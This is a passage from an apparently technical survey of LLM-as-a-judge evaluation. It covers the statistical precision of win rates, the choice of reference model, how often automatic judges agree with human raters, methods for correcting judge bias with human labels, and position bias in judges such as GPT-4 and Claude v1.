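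Some of the advantage over MT-Bench must come from having 500 prompts instead of 80 two-turn questions, but how the prompts were selected also matters. Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to WildChat and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.92 for the selected prompts and 0.46 for the random ones.

Separability only measures whether a test gives consistent results, and a judge with a strong bias can be consistently wrong. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical prompts. A model that is good at code could do better on Arena-Hard than with the general public.

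The new reference model has also become outdated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists scores for 72 models on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, leads with 0.79, and the tenth-ranked model has 0.67. A later version, Arena-Hard 2.0, has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative writing requests.

### The error of a win rate

The test instructions are a sample of all the requests that people might make, and a different sample would give a somewhat different win rate. If every verdict is a win or a loss and $p$ is the win rate as a fraction, the standard error in percentage points is

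$$\text{SE} = 100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a win rate near 50% on 805 instructions, the standard error is $100\sqrt{0.25/805}$, or about 1.8 points. The win rate will be within two standard errors, or 3.5 points, of its long-run value about 95% of the time. Counting ties as half points reduces the error, as does using AlpacaEval's probabilities, because these scores vary less than zeros and ones with the same average.

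In AlpacaFarm's simulation, PPO had a win rate of 46.8% and best-of-1,024 had 45.0%, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.7 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.7^2}$, or 2.5 points. The gap of 1.8 points is smaller than that, so the simulation does not show that PPO is better. In the human evaluation, PPO's lead over best-of-1,024 is 4.4 points, or 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of about two. PPO's simulated lead of 10 points over SFT 10k is about four standard errors, which is convincing evidence that PPO is better than SFT 10k.

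By the same calculation, a gap of 1.8 points would need about 5,900 instructions to reach the threshold. Comparing confidence intervals, as Li and colleagues do, is even stricter. With 805 instructions and win rates near 50%, two models must be about 7 points apart for their intervals not to overlap, while a test of the difference requires a gap of about 5 points.

Using more test instructions does not reduce every kind of error. Retraining the model with a different random seed might change the win rate, and the formula does not account for this variation or for any systematic bias in the judge, such as a preference for long answers.

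### Comparing two models on the same instructions

The calculation above treats the two win rates as if they came from separate sets of instructions. But both models answer the same instructions, so their win rates share some of the random variation. If text-davinci-003 answers a question badly, for example, both models will probably win on it. A paired test removes this shared variation by using the difference between the two models' results on each instruction.

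The simplest paired test is the sign test. Suppose that PPO won 377 of the 805 comparisons and best-of-1,024 won 362, which match their win rates to within a tenth of a point, and that their results differed on 201 instructions. PPO must then have done better on 108 of these and best-of-1,024 on 93. The test ignores the other 604 instructions and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each model were equally likely to do better. The standard error of the 15-win difference is $\sqrt{201}$, or about 14 wins, which is 1.8 points of win rate instead of 2.5.

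Even this wouldn't separate the two methods, since the difference is only about one standard error. If the results were unrelated, the two models would differ on about 400 instructions and pairing would gain nothing. A lead of 15 wins would reach the usual significance threshold only if they differed on at most 58. Pairing therefore helps more when the models are similar, and tends to help most with two versions of the same model.

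### From two win rates to a head-to-head prediction

The Bradley-Terry model can also turn two win rates against a shared reference into a head-to-head prediction. Suppose model A beats the reference 60% of the time and model B beats it 45% of the time. The difference in strength between two competitors is the logarithm of the odds of winning. A is therefore $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41$ units stronger than the reference, and B is $\ln(0.45/0.55) = -0.20$ units stronger, which means slightly weaker. The difference between them is 0.61, so

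$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.61}} = 0.65$$

The formula can also compare gaps at different points on the scale. If two models have win rates of 95% and 90% against the reference, it predicts that the first will beat the second 68% of the time. A five-point gap near 100% therefore corresponds to a larger head-to-head advantage than a fifteen-point gap near 50%.

Dubois and colleagues use similar reasoning in their paper on length control. After fitting their regression to verdicts against GPT-4 Turbo, they can predict the leaderboard with any other listed model as the reference, without collecting new verdicts from the judge.

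These predictions assume that each model has one strength that applies against every opponent. Without that assumption, we can conclude far less from the two win rates. Suppose A beats the reference on every instruction where B does, and on another 15% of instructions. On that 15%, A's answer is better than the reference's and B's is worse, so a consistent judge should prefer A's. On the other 85%, both models win or both lose, so the verdicts don't show which is better. A's true win rate against B could therefore be anywhere from 15% to 100%.

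Even a judge that ranks models consistently on each instruction can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A overall. Suppose it ranks three models, from best to worst, as A, B, C on one instruction, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. Each model in the cycle then beats the next on two of the three instructions, so no assignment of strengths to the models can reproduce these results.

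### When the verdicts themselves form a cycle

Automatic judges are not fully consistent either. A judge's verdicts are non-transitive if it prefers A's answer to B's and B's to C's, but C's to A's. Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles with AlpacaEval's instructions and judging prompt, using GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. They had each judge compare each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged its preferences.

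With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on 4% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case. This is close to the 25% that random verdicts would produce, because two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are cycles.

Position bias partly explains these cycles. They were much more common on instructions where at least one verdict changed with the order of the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed at least one verdict in this way on over 96% of instructions. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may apply different criteria to different pairs when the answers are about equally good.

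Changing the judge's prompt helped little. Adding a checklist slightly reduced the cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

When Xu and colleagues averaged the results over all the instructions, they found no case among 20 models where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as long as the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders. A few such cycles appeared when the order was random, as it is in AlpacaEval. The win rates still did not fit the formula exactly. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. By the formula, GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. With 805 instructions, the four-point difference could be partly chance, so this one example is weak evidence.

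Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any given pair of rankings. The others may not have moved far, since one swap between neighbours changes two ranks. Still, a difference of one place on a leaderboard may come from the choice of reference.

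Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry strengths to all the results. With length control, this raised Kendall's correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 20 models, which form 190 pairs, the improvement means that four more pairs are in the same order as in Chatbot Arena. The method also requires ten times as many comparisons as a fixed reference. To avoid most of them, the team also tested a tournament in which a new model first meets an opponent from the middle of the ranking, then stronger or weaker ones depending on its results. A new model needs only about five opponents on a leaderboard of 20, and the final ranking was nearly as good.

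### Choosing the reference model

Many evaluators will keep using a single reference because it is simple and requires fewer comparisons. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested which models work best as the reference. They had five open models judge every pair of answers from 22 models to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, for a total of 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 overall.

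From these verdicts they calculated the ranking with each of the 22 models as the reference. They compared each ranking with the one from all pairs and with people's ranking on the Arena leaderboard in September 2025. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Both correlations are Kendall's.

| Reference model | Correlation with the all-pairs ranking | Correlation with the Arena ranking | Informative comparisons (%) |
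|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.922 | 0.486 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.870 | 0.381 | 53.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 | – |

The best references were models from the middle of the ranking, such as Gemma 3 27B. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, was the worst reference by both correlations with all five judges. Compared with the all-pairs ranking, 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order with Gemma as the reference, and 21 were with o3.

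The choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Averaged over all references, the correlation with the Arena ranking ranged from 0.34 for the weakest judge, Qwen3 8B, to 0.51 for the best, GPT-OSS 120B. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the reference.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern when they ranked 11 older models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best references, each giving a correlation of 0.964 with the all-pairs ranking. Falcon 40B, a weak model from 2023, was the worst at 0.600. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo was second worst at 0.782, which is a concern for AlpacaEval 2.0 because it also uses a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as its reference.

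The last column of the table helps explain the results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative about two models if their verdicts against the reference differ. Suppose 20 models answer an instruction and 10 of them beat the reference. The verdicts then separate each winner from each loser, or 100 of the 190 pairs. If only 2 models beat the reference, the verdicts separate just 36 pairs. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so wins and losses against it separated no pairs there. The percentages in the table can be higher than wins and losses alone would give because the judges used a five-level scale, so a narrow loss also differs from a clear one. Across the 22 references, the share of informative comparisons accounted for 59% of the variation in the correlation with the all-pairs ranking.

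An uninformative reference also increases the number of instructions needed. In a sign test between two models, suppose that one does better on a share $q$ of the informative instructions. To detect this with 80% probability in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of informative instructions must be about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q - 0.5}\right)^2$$

Dividing $n$ by the share of informative instructions gives the size of the test set. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated it for the most and least informative references:

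| Share won by the better model | Informative instructions needed | Total with o3 Mini as the reference | Total with o3 as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

The 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0 and the 805 of AlpacaEval are too few to detect a 55% edge reliably, even with the best reference, but both can be enough to detect a 60% edge. The required numbers of instructions are also somewhat low, because they are based on a one-sided test, which assumes that the researcher knows in advance which model should be better. A two-sided test for a 55% edge would need about 780 informative instructions instead of 617.

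The Wilcoxon signed-rank test makes better use of the same verdicts because it accounts for how much better or worse each model did against the reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that with an average reference, for which 54% of comparisons are informative, the test would need 930 prompts to detect a 55% edge, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. That is still more than either test set contains.

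Adding prompts helps some references much more than others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 50 to 750. With around 600 or more, single-reference rankings on average matched the human ranking about as well as the all-pairs ranking did. The ranking that used o3 as the reference still matched it much less well, even with all 750.

These results are limited evidence about people's preferences. The all-pairs ranking comes from the same judge as the rankings it is used to assess, so a high correlation with it means only that the reference reproduces that judge's opinion with fewer comparisons. Qwen3 235B was one of the worst references by this standard, at 0.844, but its ranking was the second closest to people's, at 0.571. The comparison with people's rankings is also limited, because the Arena's voters were judging responses to their own prompts, not to these 750.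 The case against o3 is stronger because it came last by both standards.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an outside reference to compare two or three models. Three models form three pairs, so comparing them directly takes the same number of verdicts as comparing each with a fourth. A researcher with a new training method can use the new model as the reference and compare each existing method with it. For a full leaderboard, they recommend choosing a reference of middling performance and doing a trial run to check that it is informative. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst candidates.

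AlpacaFarm's original reference, text-davinci-003, was about as good as the models under test, so it fits this advice better than GPT-4 Turbo, the reference in AlpacaEval 2.0. But as the models on the list improve, a middling reference becomes a weak one. The evaluators then have to pick a stronger reference and run every comparison again, because win rates against the old reference can't be compared with win rates against the new one.

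## How often automatic judges agree with people

With a good reference model and enough instructions, an evaluator can measure a judge's preferences precisely, but people may not share those preferences. Agreement measures how often the judge and people choose the same response in a single comparison, and rank correlation measures how similarly they rank whole models. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other, though readers often confuse the two.

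### Two judges with the same agreement

Suppose models X, Y and Z each answer 900 instructions, and people prefer X's answer to the reference model's 540 times, Y's 450 times and Z's 360 times. Two judges each disagree with people on 300 of the 900 comparisons for every model, so both agree with people 67% of the time. The first judge gets a third of each model's wins and a third of its losses wrong. The second does the same for X and Y but is biased toward Z's style, and all 300 of its errors on Z count a loss as a win.

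| Model | Win rate according to people | Even-handed judge | Judge that favours Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Y | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Z | 40.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

The even-handed judge ranks the models correctly because its errors pull every win rate toward 50% by the same factor. But the gaps between models shrink to a third of their true size, so an evaluator needs about nine times as many instructions to detect them. The other judge ranks the worst model, Z, first, and a much smaller bias toward Z would have been enough to do this. The even-handed judge makes 180 errors in Z's favour and 120 against it. With 211 in favour and 89 against, Z would rank above X.

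AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators resemble the even-handed judge, because their ranking correlated at 0.98 with people's even though many of their verdicts were wrong. The mock judge that always picks the longer answer resembles the biased one.

### AlpacaFarm's 65%

The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth crowdworker did (66%). The best single GPT-4 prompt that Dubois and colleagues tried reached 68%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the fourth crowdworker was only 16 points above chance.

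The team also compared majority votes, and the majority of four simulated annotators differed from the majority of four crowdworkers on 38% of comparisons. If the simulated annotators made only random errors, voting should cancel many of them and bring the result closer to people's. It didn't, which suggests that the simulated annotators and the crowdworkers have somewhat different preferences. Some of the disagreement must also come from chance in the human votes, because the majority of four people can differ from that of a larger group.

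### MT-Bench's 85%

Zheng and colleagues report much higher figures. Their 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They define agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen labeller give the same verdict on a random question.

| Votes | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts | Random guessing |
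|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| First turn, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Second turn, ties counted | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Second turn, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |

On non-tied votes, GPT-4 seems to agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. Its first-turn lead is four percentage points, based on 859 votes comparing GPT-4 with experts and 479 comparing experts with each other. That lead is just under two standard errors, even if all the votes are independent.

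There is also an arithmetic reason to expect a judge to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. If each expert takes the majority view with probability $p$, two experts agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a judge that always takes the majority view agrees with a single expert with probability $p$. An agreement of 81% between experts gives $p = 0.89$. GPT-4's 85% is below that and below the 90% that Zheng and colleagues measured between single experts and the experts' majority, although that majority presumably included each expert's own vote. GPT-4 predicted expert votes well in 2023, but a better judge could have agreed with experts more often.

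When a labeller's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed the labeller GPT-4's explanation. Labellers called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers think GPT-4's judgements may help people judge better. But a fluent argument for a wrong verdict might also change some votes, and the figures don't distinguish the two effects.

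### What leaving out ties removes

The 85% agreement rate leaves out ties, which excludes about a third of the votes. Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers, so leaving out ties removes the comparisons on which the judge was least reliable.

The effect is plain in the team's second test, on 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Agreement with ties counted | Agreement with ties left out | Comparisons left |
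|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

The two weaker judges agree with people almost as often as GPT-4 does when ties are excluded, but they fall at least 10 points behind when ties are included, because they often failed to give a usable verdict. A paper that reports only the non-tied figure should also report how many comparisons it dropped.

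### Why the two papers differ

AlpacaFarm's annotators had to pick a winner every time, so the hard cases stayed in the data. For the training labels, crowdworkers compared pairs of answers from the same model, SFT 10k, and some pairs differed only in punctuation. The agreement test presumably used similar pairs. The instructions told crowdworkers to choose "slightly better" when the difference was marginal, which they did about 18% of the time. The team treated these choices like any other preference. In MT-Bench, by contrast, a labeller might compare an answer from GPT-4 with one from an untuned LLaMA.

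People also agreed with each other much less in AlpacaFarm. A crowdworker matched the majority of three others 66% of the time, while two of Zheng and colleagues' experts matched each other 81% of the time on non-tied votes. These figures don't involve the automatic judge, so the difference must come from the comparisons, the treatment of ties and the people.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed more often when the gap between the two models was larger. They agreed on about 70% of non-tied votes when the models had similar win rates, and on nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Part of this rise requires no skill at judging individual answers. If two judges each prefer the stronger model on 95% of questions, they will agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, even if their exceptions are unrelated. For evenly matched models the same calculation gives 50%, so 70% agreement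 on close pairs is better evidence of good judgement than 95% on unequal ones.

An average like 85% therefore depends on which models the researchers included, and the models at the top of a leaderboard are close together. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge Arena conversations in which Claude Opus 4 met one of three strong rivals. Their estimates of the judges' error rates imply the following agreement with visitors' votes:

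| Claude Opus 4 against | Claude's win rate according to people | GPT-4o-mini's agreement | GPT-5.2's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.1% | 56% | 56% |

Each agreement figure is based on only 41 to 49 votes and has a standard error of about 7 points, so the table can't show which judge is better. The average, 63%, is well below the 2023 headline figure. GPT-5.2 is far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, but it had a harder task, and votes between two good answers may depend on tastes that no judge can predict.

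### When the voters are wrong

All of these figures use human votes as the standard. This is reasonable for a poem, where the evaluator wants to know what readers prefer, but much less so for a proof or a program, which a voter may not have the time or knowledge to check. The earlier studies of imitation models and Arena votes both found that people overlooked factual errors, so an automatic judge that correctly penalized such errors would agree with human votes less often.

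Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) base *JudgeBench* on this objection. They argue that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. If the instruction is to name the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't follow the instruction, and any correct answer is better than both.

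To get pairs with a known winner, they started from exam, reasoning, maths and programming questions that a program can mark. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The team kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers, and paired one of each. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. A second model helped remove answers that the marking program had rejected only for their format. This left 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on programming.

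Judges compare each pair in both orders. A judge scores a point if it picks the correct answer twice, or once with a tie in the other order. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the level of guessing, which is right for a judge that guesses once and keeps the same answer in both orders. A judge that guesses separately for each order would score only 25%, which helps explain how PandaLM, a small model trained specifically to judge, could score 13%.

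GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own solution first. The table shows some results with that prompt.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Programming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
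| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

GPT-4o's score is biased slightly downward because the team selected questions on which GPT-4o was inconsistent. On a second set, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o scored only 53.9% on that set, so the selection doesn't fully explain its weakness. Both sets consist of deliberately difficult pairs, so neither measures a judge's error rate on ordinary requests.

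GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the underlying problems, close to its score as a judge, but the two scores were further apart in some subjects. It solved 73.8% of the programming problems but judged only 59.5% of the programming pairs correctly. In maths it was better at judging (75.0%) than at solving (58.9%).

### Judges that reason first

The last three models in the table are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. All three beat GPT-4o in every subject, by more than 25 points in reasoning and programming and by 5 to 17 points in knowledge and maths. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) found a similar gap in programming. Judges without such reasoning, including Claude 3.5, scored below 60% on pairs where guessing gives 50%, and reasoning models did clearly better. Unit tests, small programs that check other programs, were harder to judge than code or repairs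 to it.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of reasoning by testing the same small Qwen 3 models with reasoning on and off, which avoids the other differences between older and newer models. On RewardBench, reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.8 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation. Reasoning raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% on the benchmark's reasoning tasks, but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on ordinary chat. On safety questions, a written list of criteria worked better than reasoning (95.3% against 87.7%). The 0.6-billion-parameter model stayed below 50% on the difficult chat pairs even with reasoning.

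Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran the same kind of comparison on JudgeBench and two versions of RewardBench, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Relative to the extra computation, reasoning helped most on maths and programming. It helped little on safety and knowledge, and sometimes made results worse. In the cases they examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and made judgments worse when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. They therefore trained a router that selects which comparisons to send to the reasoning mode within a fixed budget.

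Given these results, reasoning judges are the sensible choice for questions with a right answer. The results don't show that reasoning makes a judge agree more with people's preferences when there is no right answer, as with travel blogs. Evaluators who want to measure those preferences still need to collect some human judgments.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

Collecting more automatic verdicts can't replace human raters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons alone carry no information about how much of a model's apparent strength is quality and how much is the judge's bias toward some feature of its answers. If a judge prefers a model that writes in lists, for example, the lists may be better or the judge may merely like them, and both explanations fit its verdicts equally well. On 48 sets of real verdicts, increasing the number of comparisons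 26-fold did nothing to separate quality from bias.

A small set of human votes can supply the missing information. Suppose an automatic judge gives a model a 60% win rate on 1,000 instructions. People and the judge then both evaluate responses to 100 other instructions, drawn at random from the same source. The model wins 50 of these according to people and 58 according to the judge. Chen and colleagues compare several ways to combine the human and automatic results.

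Prediction-powered inference (PPI) assumes that the judge is as generous on the 1,000 as on the 100. It subtracts the 8-point excess and arrives at 52%. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human result and gives the judge only as much weight, $\lambda$, as it has earned:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar J_{\text{large}} - \bar J_{\text{small}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the win rate from human verdicts on the small set, and $\bar J$ is the win rate from the judge's verdicts on each set. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The best value of $\lambda$ rises with the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's.

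The third method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing and works with the judge's error rates. Let $q_1$ be the share of human-judged wins that the judge also calls wins, and $q_0$ the same share for losses. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the judge will report

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, suppose the judge recognises 39 of the 50 wins and 31 of the 50 losses, so $q_1 = 0.78$ and $q_0 = 0.62$. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is then $0.22/0.40$, or 55%. With the same counts, PPI++ has a best $\lambda$ of about 0.37 and gives an estimate of 50.7%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the least stable of the three because it divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is close to zero when the judge is close to guessing. In simulations with $q_0 = q_1 = 0.6$, its confidence intervals were about ten times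 as wide as those of PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, but fits them by maximum likelihood under constraints.

Chen and colleagues corrected the judges' win rates on the Arena data using a random tenth of the human votes, and repeated this 1,000 times. Without correction, the 90% confidence intervals never contained the true win rate when GPT-4o-mini judged Gemini 2.5 Pro or when either judge assessed Qwen3. People slightly preferred Qwen3 to Claude, but GPT-4o-mini's error rates imply that it would give Claude a win rate of about 62%. After correction with PPI++, close to 90% of the intervals contained the true win rate.

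### How little a weak judge adds

The corrected intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so the hundreds of automatic verdicts did not make the estimate more precise in this test.

Chen and colleagues' variance formula explains why. With an unlimited supply of automatic verdicts, the best correction makes each human label worth $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For two evenly matched models and a judge whose errors are even-handed, $\rho$ is twice the agreement minus 1:

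| Agreement with people | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 110 |
| 75% | 133 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 95% | 526 |

An automatic judge that agrees with people as often as AlpacaFarm measured saves a tenth of the human work. It saves much more only when it is nearly always right, and the correction matters less in that case.

A judge is of limited help when it is no better than the models it evaluates. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge recognises right and wrong answers 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the judge will flag 9 of the 10 wrong ones, but also 9 of the 90 right ones, so half of its flags are false alarms. By the same formula, adding this judge's verdicts makes 100 human labels as informative as 164. If both accuracies rise to 99%, the figure is 196, and it approaches 200 as they near 100%. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating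 Indeterminacy* (2025) cites a paper whose title gives this limit for a judge at the frontier, which "won't beat twice the data".

Corrections also don't carry over well from one pair of models to another. In Chen and colleagues' estimates, GPT-4o-mini recognised 74% of Claude's losses to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 44% of its losses to Qwen3. Even allowing for the small samples, an evaluator who used the first rate for the second pair could pick the wrong winner. Each new model on a leaderboard may therefore need its own human votes, and the corrected win rate will still reproduce the voters' mistakes.

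## Position bias, self-preference and errors of knowledge in automatic judges

Human votes can be used to correct a judge's win rate, but votes on one pair of models may not help with the next pair. Evaluators therefore also try to find out what triggers the judge's errors and prevent them. The usual test is to change something that should not matter, such as the order of the two answers, and check whether the verdict changes.

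### The swap test

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues needed pairs of about equally good answers, so they had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice, with enough randomness to make the answers differ slightly. Three judges then compared each of the 80 pairs in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable reply |
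|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Claude v1 picked whichever answer came first on three quarters of the pairs, partly because it preferred the name "Assistant A", which the prompt gave to the first answer, over "Assistant B". When the team changed the names, Claude v1 gave the same verdict in both orders 56% of the time. Its remaining inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured the second answer.

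Warning GPT-4 against position bias and asking it for an explanation made little difference. When both instructions were removed from the standard prompt, its consistency fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, or by two pairs out of 80.

GPT-4's explanations can also hide its position bias. In one case it compared answers by GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B to a question about business etiquette in Japan, and preferred whichever answer it read first. Each time it justified the choice by the range of topics covered, citing dress code and language for GPT-3.5's answer, and forms of address and eye contact for Vicuna's. Both explanations are plausible, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt the verdict.

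Automatic judges struggle most with near-identical answers. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with other models, its verdict was the same in both orders on 67.5% of questions against Claude v1, 73.8% against Vicuna-13B and 98.8% against LLaMA-13B. Consistency on near-identical answers also varied by subject, from 86% of maths and coding pairs to 42% of writing pairs and 36% of humanities pairs. An inconsistent verdict does little harm if neither answer is better. But the models at the top of a leaderboard are also close together, and evaluators most need a judge that can detect small differences there.

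Zheng and colleagues suspect that position bias comes from the judges' training data or from the way language models process text from left to right, but they did not test either explanation. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) documented the same bias at about the same time.

### Random order or both orders

Evaluators can show each pair in a random order, as AlpacaEval does, or judge every pair in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as ties. Suppose a judge compares a model with the reference on 1,000 instructions. On 700 of them, the verdict does not depend on the order, and the model wins 420 and loses 280. On the other 300, the judge picks whichever answer comes first.

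| Procedure | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model always shown first | (420 + 300) / 1,000 | 72% |
| Model always shown second | 420 / 1,000 | 42% |
| Random order | (420 + about 150) / 1,000 | about 57% |
| Both orders, conflicts count as half a win | (420 + 150) / 1,000 | 57% |
| Both orders, conflicts left out | 420 / 700 | 60% |

With a fixed order, a model's win rate changes by 30 points depending on whether its answer is shown first. Randomizing the order or judging each pair in both orders removes this advantage, and the two methods give the same win rate on average if conflicting verdicts count as half a win. On 1,000 instructions, the standard error is about 1.6 points with random order and 1.3 points with both orders, because half wins reduce the variance. But judging both orders takes 2,000 verdicts, and using those on 2,000 instructions in random order would reduce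 the standard error to 1.1 points. Random order is therefore better if more instructions are available. On a fixed test such as AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, judging both orders is more precise.

Neither method recovers the preferences the judge missed. If people would prefer the model's answer on 200 of the 300 order-dependent instructions, its true win rate is 62%, but both methods still give about 57%. Once the order is balanced, position bias no longer favours either model, but it pulls win rates toward 50%, which makes real differences harder to detect.

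Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three sample judgements to the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5% and Claude v1's from 23.8% to 63.7%. GPT-3.5's rose to 55.0%, but its bias shifted from the first answer to the second. The longer prompt quadrupled the cost, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as before despite its greater consistency, so the team kept the shorter prompt.

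### Position bias in later judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges in 2025 by showing them two copies of the same answer, and concluded that position bias had become negligible. None of the judges scored above 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing the first answer. However, the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 had already passed this test by always declaring a tie. They included Claude v1, which showed a strong position bias when the answers differed slightly.

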